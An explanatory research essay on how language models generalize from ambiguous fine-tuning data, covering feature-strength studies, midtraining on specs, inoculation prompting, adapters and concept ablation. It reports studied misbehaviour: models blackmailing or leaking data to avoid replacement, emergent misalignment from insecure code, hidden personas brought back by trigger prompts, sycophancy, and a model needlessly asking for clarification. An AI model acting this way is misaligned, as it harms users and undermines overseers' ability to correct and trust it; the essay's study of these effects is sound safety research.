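### Who decides what counts as quality?

Whether length is spurious depends on what the reward model is for. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four extra inputs: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the request. The AUC for predicting raters' choices rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Even with the same comparisons, a developer who wants to predict raters' choices has reason to keep length as an input, while one who wants to reward only content has reason to remove it.

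This decision is most explicit in Crome, which has a language model name the qualities. In the direct-comparison version, Crome led RRM by 5.3 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash named the qualities and rewrote the answers, but by 2.6 points when the weaker Gemma 3 did. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the larger model's knowledge, but the drop suggests that part of the benefit depends on that knowledge.

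Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the true reward depends only on the qualities that the method varies. If the list omits honesty about uncertainty, for example, the method won't create any pairs specifically to teach it, and a tie between answers that differ in honesty could train the reward model to ignore it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise warn that leaving out a feature that affects people's judgements biases the estimates for the others. The language model that writes the list has usually been post-trained on raters' comparisons too, so it may omit the qualities that raters overlook.

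## Which hypothesis does a language model adopt when its fine-tuning data fit two?

A language model will learn some rule from ambiguous data even if its developer uses none of the methods described so far, and that rule is partly predictable. A 2026 study of "feature strength" tested this with pairs of text features that were completely correlated in training. In one case, every passage with the first label was Spanish and contained code, while every passage with the second label was English prose. After fine-tuning, the model labeled Spanish prose and English code by language, ignoring whether the passages contained code.

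The study covered 37 features with two values each. Some concern style (confident or hedged), some concern content (false or accurate, sycophantic or honest), and others are mechanical, such as writing everything in capitals. They form 666 pairs, 663 of which allowed passages with all four combinations of values. The study tested each of these pairs twice, for example once with Spanish code against English prose and once with English code against Spanish prose. Most of the resulting 1,326 tests used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the passages, using the same topics for both labels so that topic did not reveal the label.

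Every contest had two kinds of classifier, a fine-tuned model and a probe. Fine-tuning changes the language model's weights until it outputs the right label. A probe leaves the model unchanged and fits a linear classifier to its activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a passage.

### One number per feature

The study measures a classifier's preference in log-odds. Suppose the fine-tuned model labels Spanish prose by its language with a probability of 0.9975 and by the absence of code with a probability of 0.0025. The log-odds in favour of language are log(0.9975/0.0025), or about 6. If they are 4 on English code, the average is

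d(language, code) = (6 + 4)/2 = 5.

A negative average would mean that code had won. The study then assumes that each feature i has a strength sᵢ, and that the strengths predict every contest by subtraction:

d(i, j) ≈ sᵢ − sⱼ.

With only two features, a difference in strength can always explain the result. If language beats code by 5, strengths of 5 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do 8 and 3. With a third feature, the strengths may not fit every result. If code beats sycophancy by 3, language should beat sycophancy by 8. If the measured difference is 7, no set of strengths fits all three results exactly. The study therefore uses the strengths with the smallest sum of squared errors, which give differences of 4.67 for language over code, 2.67 for code over sycophancy and 7.33 for language over sycophancy.

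To test the assumption, the study left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the others, and predicted the missing result. The predicted winner was correct in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third at least 98% of the time with both kinds of classifier. The rankings were similar in four other models, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. But the method can't predict how an unmeasured feature will do, because each prediction requires results from other contests involving both features.

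For probes, there is a simple explanation of why one number is enough. Suppose the average activation of a passage is a baseline, plus or minus a vector a for the first feature, plus or minus a vector b for the second. Training contrasts passages at +a + b with passages at −a − b, so the probe points roughly in the direction a + b. Its score on a passage where the features conflict, at +a − b, is then

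(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

The score therefore favours the feature that changes the activations more. If |a| is 3 and |b| is 2, it favours the first feature by 5. This account fits the probes well but fits fine-tuning less well. Fine-tuned models relied on exact marks, such as a planted word, much more than the marks' small effect on the activations would suggest.

### Which features lose

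The language of a passage and leetspeak (such as writing "3" for "e") were among the strongest features, and both show in every line. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, lying and an emotional tone appeared together in the training data. The classifier then had to label a flatly worded passage in which every sentence was false, beginning with a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. It labeled the passage by its tone, with log-odds of 5.6, or about 270 to 1.

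A larger model helps somewhat. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on the same passages made all the safety-related features stronger, with a large gain for harmfulness and smaller gains for the others.

The weak features were also the hardest to teach with exceptions. The study added exceptions with a third combination of features to the training data, labelled them by the weaker feature, and tested the classifier on the fourth combination. In the running example, this would mean adding Spanish prose labelled "prose" and testing on English code. The classifier followed the weaker feature for 69% of pairs but systematically failed to do so when the strengths differed by more than about 12.7. Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. When the study instead added only a limited number of exceptions, their effect depended on their number, not their share of the data.

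### Naming the intended feature

A developer who knows the intended feature can state it in the fine-tuning prompt. In the study, the neutral prompt described each passage only as belonging to category X or Y. The explicit prompt specified the feature, for example with an instruction to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else.

In fine-tuning, naming a feature moved the classifier towards it in the large majority of cases, including most of those where it had been losing, though the shift was not always enough to make it win. A few of the strongest features had less influence when named, probably because they had little left to gain. Naming worked even for lying with the 27-billion-parameter model.

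The instruction hardly affected the probes, even though the model processed it before the passage. It changed the model's answer but had little effect on how the model represented the passage. So if a developer wants a monitor for lying but their examples of lying all share some other property, fine-tuning a model with an explicit prompt may work better than fitting a probe.

### Where the ranking breaks down

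Which of two correlated features a model learns in fine-tuning sometimes depends on the direction of the correlation, so assigning each feature a single strength cannot always predict the result. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but it learned confidence when confident passages were sad and hedged ones were happy. Reversing the correlation also changed which feature the model learned when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with the use of brackets. These reversals were more common when the two features had related effects on the activations, but the study found no rule that predicts them.

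When two features were of similar strength, the model used neither in about 40% of fine-tuning runs and gave nearly every passage the same label. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used.

An automated research system carried out most of the study's experiments, following a person's ideas, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. According to the write-up, the overall story has about an 80% chance of being right, and it is more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The biggest concern it reports is data quality, because a person only spot-checked the generated passages. If the passages labelled "lying" contained only mild falsehoods, for example, lying would look weaker than it is. Making the losing features more extreme, as a check, shifted the fine-tuning results by 3.7 on average and reversed 58% of the close contests, but it didn't reverse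 the decisive ones and barely changed the probe results.

### Earlier evidence from prompts

Researchers had found similar preferences in older models without any fine-tuning. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labelled examples. In the main illustration, the examples were positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, so the label could refer to sentiment or to topic. GPT-3 favoured sentiment by 92.4% to 7.6%. Adding an instruction to classify by topic raised topic's share to 98.9%, and replacing the labels 1 and 0 with "movie" and "food" worked just as well.

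On tasks with pairs of texts, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, the plain version of GPT-3 tended to use shallow cues like shared words rather than meaning. The version with instruction tuning, an early form of post-training, used the relation that the dataset was meant to test. The tuned model also responded better to instructions. Telling it to use the alternative feature raised its agreement with that feature by 24.2 points, while the same instruction lowered the plain model's agreement by 2.4. But when the tuned model strongly preferred one feature, such as sentiment over punctuation, neither instructions nor unambiguous examples overcame the preference. So even this early post-training changed which hypothesis the model adopted by default and, to some extent, how far a developer could alter it.

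Real assistants' training data also contain accidental correlations of this kind. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter Tülu 3 models, which share the same fine-tuning demonstrations. All three had learned such patterns. For instance, they left out their usual friendly opening when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently.

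### Does the default stay the same?

The ranking of features was similar across several finished models, which suggests that pretraining leads to much the same preferences each time. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how preferences change during pretraining by testing checkpoints (saved copies) of open models. One test used sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 solved 81% of these final sums after 2.17 trillion training tokens. At 2.19 trillion it solved none, because it continued the sequence instead, and at 2.21 trillion it solved 81.7%. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were steady throughout.

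Another test is more relevant to the question of value targets. The examples in the prompt were claims that sounded true and were true, or sounded false and were false. The test claims were surprising truths and common misconceptions. Checkpoints switched back and forth between judging by truth and by plausibility.

The same instability appeared in fine-tuning. Training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same insecure code, some became more likely to choose misaligned answers and others became slightly safer. The changes between checkpoints aren't just noise from the last few training steps, since one more step made almost no difference to a checkpoint's behaviour on the prompt tests, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the changes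 without removing them.

These differences can survive post-training. The researchers took two OLMo 3 checkpoints, one that had done well on their tests (after 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that had done badly (after 4.9 trillion), and gave both the same general post-training, including 1,000 safety examples. They then wrote the start of harmful answers and tested whether the models would continue them. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of these attacks and the later one 21%. However, a checkpoint's behaviour on one dataset usually predicted its behaviour on another poorly. Measures of how simple a checkpoint's internal solution was didn't reliably identify the checkpoints that did well either, so simplicity bias alone doesn't explain the switching.

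### Is the spread of a behaviour predictable?

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, reach a more encouraging result. They fine-tuned five released assistants to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others, such as home repairs. Let p_in be the rate inside the training domain and p_out the rate in another domain. Across models and training settings, the two rates roughly followed

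Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 90% becomes 1.28). The constants α and β depend on the pair of domains. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, for example, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. At 90% in medicine, the figure for repairs would be 61%.

The line accounted for at least 90% of the variance in all 14 main comparisons. Changing the strength of regularization mostly moved models along the line, so the behaviour spread less only when the model had also learned it less well. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter for unsafe advice, with a slope of 0.37 from medicine to repairs, compared with 0.63 when training only the first three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behaviour was about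 as common in new domains as in the training domain.

Predicting a model that was not used to fit the line was harder. The median share of variance explained was 94% for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 was one of the clearest exceptions. When it learned unsafe advice about extreme sports, its slope for medical advice was only 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

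This doesn't directly contradict the results of Wen and colleagues. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the fine-tuning of five finished assistants, whereas Wen and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to different checkpoints. The tasks also differ. Unsafe advice about medicine is much closer to unsafe advice about repairs than insecure code is to harmful answers in general. Instruction tuning may also have made the finished assistants more alike.

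On a line with a positive slope, training that makes a behaviour more common in one domain should also make it more common in the other. A checkpoint that learns to write insecure code and becomes safer elsewhere can't have stayed on such a line. Fine-tuning a series of checkpoints on unsafe medical advice and plotting the results would show whether the line holds during pretraining. Until somebody does this, a developer can reasonably use the line to compare fine-tuning runs on a model where it has already been measured, but has little basis for applying it to a new base model.

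The line also gives no information about which other traits will change. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained models towards each of 24 traits and measured the effect on the other 23. With fine-tuning on demonstrations, the pattern of side effects in one model correlated at 0.71 with the pattern in others, but at only 0.42 with the pattern from reinforcement learning towards the same traits. Some side effects were unwelcome. For example, training on demonstrations of cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. When Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the side effects from descriptions of the traits, its forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.35 at most.

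In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found descriptions even less useful. They trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The similarity between two values' descriptions had a correlation of just 0.05 with how much training on one affected the other. Measures based on the model's activations while it applied the values reached 0.45. Experiments on a similar model with the same training method are therefore a better guide than reasoning about what the training data mean.

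### From classifiers to aims

The feature-strength results apply most directly to reward models, which, like the classifiers, take a finished text and output a judgement. In a test on 21 of the features, a reward model trained on comparisons in which quality coincided with a style feature followed the same ranking as the classifiers.

The study also trained models to behave differently on the two kinds of passage, for instance cheerfully after one and gloomily after the other. When one feature was clearly stronger, the behaviour always followed the feature the classifier had used. Refusals and warnings mostly followed it too. These results show which cue in a request triggers a trained behaviour, but not what the assistant's value target is. A model can label lies perfectly without being honest, since the same ability would help it lie convincingly. The weakness of lying as a cue also doesn't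 show that a model lacks the concept or can't learn to be honest.

Experiments on traits come closer, because they measure what a model does in new situations, but they still rely on another language model to judge the answers. An assistant that aimed at rater approval would score the same as one that aimed at goodness wherever the judge misses the same mistakes as the raters.

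## Can developers specify the intended hypothesis without more labels?

Choosing among the heads that DivDis trains requires a few labels on cases where the heads disagree, and a developer may not have any. Instructions can sometimes specify the intended hypothesis instead. In the feature-strength study, naming the intended feature in the fine-tuning prompt usually shifted the model towards using it.

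Other methods also change what a model learns without changing the labels, but each requires the developer to know something different. Model spec midtraining trains the model on documents about the intended values before fine-tuning, so the developer must be able to describe those values. With inoculation prompting, the developer only has to name the unwanted trait, then ask for it during training but not afterwards. Concept ablation fine-tuning requires the direction in the network's activations that represents the unwanted concept, which is removed during fine-tuning.

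### Describing the values before fine-tuning

A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations. In this stage, the model trains on a large, varied set of synthetic documents that discuss the spec.

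In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used chats in which an assistant states its preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from liking cheap, widely available things or from liking American things. The researchers wrote a spec for each explanation and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each one. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese chats. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The other took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions.

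Documents that praise affordability might make a model favour affordable things whatever it learns about cheese. Li and colleagues therefore also tested models that had trained on the documents and on general chat but not on the cheese data, and these showed the values less strongly. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, propose a stricter test. If the documents change how the model generalizes from the cheese data, the two together should do more than the sum of their separate effects:

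T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese) + T(neither) > 0.

T is how often the model expresses the value. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models with both sets of documents. The expression was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. In Llama, the cheese data added 16 points to the effect of the pro-America documents but nothing detectable to the effect of the affordability documents. In Mistral-Nemo, it detectably increased only the effect of the affordability documents. They had only one training run per case and had to reconstruct some of the original materials, so the results are noisy. Still, I think the cheese experiment shows that documents can settle an ambiguity in fine-tuning data, but not that they usually will.

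A test closer to practical concerns puts the model in charge of a company's email. It finds out from the messages that the company may replace it, and it can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data were simple conversations with one question and one answer, including written reasoning. The table gives the rate of harmful actions that Li and colleagues reported, and the rate that Baines and colleagues measured when they tested the same trained models again:

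| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | 67.4% | 54% | 50.9% |
| Conversations only | 48% | 47.9% | 14% | 14.0% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 3.3% | 7% | 10.7% |

For Qwen2.5, most of the improvement depended on the documents. For Qwen3, the conversations alone removed most of the harmful behaviour, and the documents made only a small further difference in the retest.

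Models trained on the documents also needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning conversations for a comparable result. However, Qwen3 got close to zero without any documents when it was trained on enough conversations that included reasoning. Li and colleagues note that midtraining may therefore add little to the very large amounts of reasoning training that developers now use, although a harder test might reveal a difference.

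### Rules or reasons?

Li and colleagues also used midtraining to compare three versions of a spec with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind each rule, and one split each rule into many subrules, which were as long in total as the explanations. Both longer versions led to less misalignment than the rules alone.

The explanations did more than the subrules to prevent models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

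Anthropic found that including reasons in training data similarly helped its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that took the harmful option in 22% of tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Using new transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values while refusing reduced it to about 3%. Both sets of transcripts demonstrated the same action, so the label "do not take the harmful option" evidently left a lot unspecified.

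Another dataset was even less similar to the test: a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this data had the same effect as 85 million tokens of transcripts resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. These results are better evidence that the model learned something general, since training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without improving much else.

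In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers think that a model without relevant safety training treats the test as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction often does. In their view, stories about admirable AIs change the model's predictions of what an AI will do next.

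The results on Gemini 3 Flash were more mixed. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote documents describing a world in which Gemini has certain good traits, and also fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of these traits. The demonstrations improved results on all four safety tests. The documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gains from the demonstrations. Early versions of the model could list the intended traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team also went many weeks without a positive result, and midtraining frequently damaged the model's general abilities.

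Data meant to teach a value can also be ambiguous, as one of the team's mistakes shows. To teach the model to check what a user wants, the team wrote examples in which the model asked users to clarify vague requests. Each example was sensible, but together they also fitted the rule "always ask", and the model began asking for clarification of questions such as "What is 1+1?"

### Documents against demonstrations

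A good description does not help much if the later training data favor a different hypothesis. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented shipping business in which a model assigns crews to trading runs. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice of crew.

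When the charter and profit conflicted in testing, a 110-billion-parameter model midtrained on the charter documents chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and one midtrained on the profit documents chose the profitable crew 92% of the time. So the basic effect of the cheese experiment also appeared in a much larger model, after 190 million tokens of midtraining.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's rate of choosing profit fell from 92% to 46%. The same share of exceptions was enough to undo the intended behaviour here, whereas in CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels had been enough to correct most of the agent's wrong behaviour. Yet in conversation, the charter model with the exceptions endorsed the charter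 about as often as the model without them, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would miss the change.

The Qwen models in the email test were somewhat more robust. With 2% of the conversations replaced by ones that contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions in 31% of cases with the documents and 65% without them. At 20%, the rate with the documents returned to 67%, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the conversations contradicted the spec.

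Baines and colleagues also checked whether the documents could teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. They left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. The charter documents raised compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. Both models followed the demonstrated clauses almost perfectly. The gains were smaller when the documents only described the two clauses, without worked examples. This is a problem for the most ambitious use of midtraining, which is to teach behaviour that nobody can demonstrate.

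Reinforcement learning can also weaken the effect. In a version of Gemma 4, the charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by 34 points after fine-tuning on demonstrations, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments. When the model reasoned in writing first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the profitable crew. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a similar loss in a model the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about AIs that behave well, and another trained on the same amount about AIs that behave badly. After reasoning training, the two did about equally well on realistic agent tests.

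Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning and that the two kinds of training strengthened each other's effects. But their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's consisted of mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks without safety training. Another difference is that OpenAI's documents were stories about AIs in general rather than an account of the model's own intended values. I think the most plausible explanation is that midtraining lasts when later rewards agree with it, but no experiment has yet varied only the rewards.

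### Asking for the unwanted trait

Developers may find it easier to name a trait they don't want than to describe all the values they do want. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) use this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding a system prompt to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait. The system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation, and they remove it after training.

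In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on answers to math questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered general requests in English but still often in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalization. The prompt determined which trait the model kept, even though the two always appeared together in the training data.

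Fine-tuning reduces the loss −log p, where p is the model's probability of the training answer. The pressure to make that answer more likely, measured by how steeply the loss falls as the answer's log-odds rise, is 1 − p. Suppose the model would use Spanish with probability 0.01 without the prompt and 0.95 with it. The prompt then cuts the pressure towards Spanish to about a twentieth, from 0.99 to 0.05. The pressure towards capitals stays high because the prompt does not make capitals any more likely.

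Tan and colleagues support this account with an experiment. They first taught a small Qwen model to speak Spanish when the prompt was "You are Bob." After that, inoculating with "You are Bob." worked about as well against Spanish as inoculating with an explicit instruction to speak it. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with "Alice" and capital letters, so the account may not be complete.

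The method can also control which trait a model learns from a mixture of examples. When half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, GPT-4.1 learned to answer in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French and never in Spanish. The developer has to know which examples show the unwanted trait.

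A general description was enough to reduce emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that normally cause it, including one of insecure code. The models still learned the narrow task but were much less likely to give harmful answers on other subjects. A prompt about writing code that did not mention any flaw in the code gave no protection, and prompts that mentioned only evil worked less well than ones that mentioned malice. Prompts can also have side effects. The Spanish prompt, for example, made GPT-4.1 learn to write in capitals less thoroughly.

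### Traits that return

A model trained this way may still have the trait but show it only under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with 90 examples in which an assistant gives answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as its favourite composer. These examples asked for an unusual answer format and were mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format.

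The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared when there was no system prompt. But when the training prompt was present, these models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time, far more often than without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, in up to 90% of answers for some models but in none for others. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", could bring it back.

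The training examples also underspecify the condition attached to the trait. "Use the persona when told to be unexpected" and "use it when the system prompt resembles this one" fit them equally well. A second inoculation prompt, about giving answers that a well-known twentieth-century person might have given, led to a much narrower condition, with the persona returning only under prompts very close to the original. Nobody can yet predict which result a given prompt will produce.

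Harmless prompts also brought back emergent misalignment in models that had been trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. One was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not cause misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

Diluting the bad data can hide the trait in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 25% when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. A developer who didn't know about the insecure code would have little reason to test that template.

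The problem was smaller under conditions closer to those in which Anthropic uses inoculation prompting. In another experiment, the inoculation prompt told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly. After training on wrong answers written by another model, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time when the prompt was restored. The rate was 11.6% after it trained on its own wrong answers, and neither harmless nor opposite prompts then had any effect. Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the training prompt from 18.4% in an ordinary run to 3.1%.

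Anthropic's researchers had reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers and reasons before giving them. Both differences may help explain the reduction. But Anthropic's tests did not include the inoculation prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues did not run full reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much of the trait a trigger could still elicit in production models.

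### An adapter in place of the prompt

Inoculation prompting needs a prompt that actually elicits the trait. Many models refuse to produce hate speech when asked, for example, and no prompt can elicit an ability that a model doesn't have. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights:

1. They train one adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. These data can come from an unrelated source.
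2. They attach this adapter to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the main dataset, which shows both wanted and unwanted traits. The first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, so the second has less reason to learn it.
3. They discard the first adapter and use the model with the second.

In one test, the main dataset contained unsafe advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained the first adapter on 5,000 ordinary chat answers that a language model had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned. The basic version of the method reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model answered in French about as much with either method.

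In another test, the training answers were in French but encoded with a cipher that no prompt could get the models to use, so the models never saw unencoded French in training. With an inoculation adapter, they learned to speak French but did not reliably learn the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop them from learning the cipher.

Across nine such tests on several model families, the adapters had the best average trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The uncertainty was large enough that their real advantage over prompting could be small. The basic version also had fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than prompting, but on average it kept less of the wanted trait. A variant that learns when to apply each adapter kept much more of the wanted trait but brought back several of the triggers. Developers also need thousands of examples that show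 the unwanted trait without the wanted one, not just the trait's name.

### Removing a concept from the activations

Inoculation supplies the unwanted trait during training so that the model need not learn it. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) instead prevents the model from using the concept at all while it trains. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describe the method in three steps:

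1. Find directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept. One way is to fine-tune the model normally, subtract its old activations from its new ones, and find the main directions of change with principal component analysis (PCA). Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many simpler features. In both cases, somebody reads the texts that score highest on each direction and decides what it represents.
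2. Fine-tune the original model while removing these directions from its activations.
3. Use the resulting model normally, without removing anything.

For a single direction v of length 1, the second step replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (v · h) v.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), then h′ is (3, 0). Two inputs that differ only along v produce the same h′, so the model can't use that difference to reduce its loss. The same operation applies to the gradients. If the intended and spurious features are perfectly correlated in the data and the removed directions contain only the spurious one, the model has to use the intended one.

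The method needs no examples on which the two hypotheses disagree. To find the directions, kh4dien and colleagues used only the training data and the fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts. On the insecure-code dataset, some of the directions responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. Removing the directions found with PCA reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model and 6 in a Mistral model, and both still learned to write insecure code. Models trained normally on fewer examples were much more misaligned at the same level of insecure coding, so the reduction did not come only from learning less. Removing random directions also helped less than removing the ones people had picked.

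The researchers also tried two multiple-choice tasks in which a spurious feature predicted the correct answer in every training example but the wrong one in the test. In the first, the model had to complete a sentence with the pronoun that fitted grammatically, and in training that pronoun's gender also matched a stereotype about a profession. In the second, each item contained two questions on different topics, such as sport and sentiment, and the model had to answer one and ignore the other. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model usually learned the wrong rule. CAFT raised test accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Sparse autoencoders worked better than PCA on these tasks, but PCA worked better on insecure code, so a developer may have to try both.

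CAFT failed when one question was about subject–verb agreement and the other about pronouns. The concepts are closely related, and the researchers had difficulty isolating directions for either one. Interpreting directions also takes a lot of manual work, and automated interpretation is still less accurate than human interpretation. Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with inoculation prompting, using their own implementation. CAFT had a worse average trade-off, although it did slightly better on traits that no prompt could elicit.

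Even perfectly removing a concept only rules out a concept somebody has recognized. The model may also represent the same concept along other directions, or the labels may fit a third hypothesis nobody has thought of. Inoculation has the same limitation, because a prompt or adapter can only account for a trait the developer already suspects.

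## Can these methods separate goodness from rater approval and an assistant stereotype?

Suppose a company post-trains a language model to advise people about medicines, using comparisons from raters with no medical training. The model may learn to aim to serve the real interests of its users and anyone else its answers affect (goodness), to win rater approval, or to match the assistant stereotype.

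The assistant stereotype is a candidate because pretraining text is full of characters, including fictional and real AI systems. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a language model learns to simulate these characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer. Where the examples leave its character open, the model draws on what it learned in pretraining. For instance, when the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock goal in stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, though they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account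 explains.

Four made-up prompts show where the three targets lead to different answers:

| Prompt | Goodness | Rater approval | Assistant stereotype | Raters' label rules out | Correct label rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine help:** can a healthy adult take ibuprofen with paracetamol? | Yes, within the usual doses | Same | Same | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Popular mistake:** a user wants antibiotics for a cold, and the raters also believe they work | Explains that they don't | Agrees with the user | Explains that they don't, as standard health advice does | Goodness and the stereotype | Approval |
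| **Hidden harm:** a user takes six medicines, two of which interact in a way the raters don't know about | Warns about the two medicines | Writes a tidy timetable for all six | Same as approval | Goodness | Approval and the stereotype |
| **Unusual role:** while placing a hospital's overnight orders, the model finds a mislabelled batch | Blocks the batch and alerts the pharmacist on duty | Same | Finishes the orders and mentions the batch in its summary | The stereotype | The stereotype |

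Routine prompts would not distinguish the three targets, however many were used. A correct label on the hidden harm would rule out both wrong targets, but only someone who knows about the interaction can supply it. The raters can rule out the stereotype without help, because anyone can see that a hospital shouldn't use a mislabelled batch. Rater approval is harder to rule out because the raters' labels agree with it in every row.

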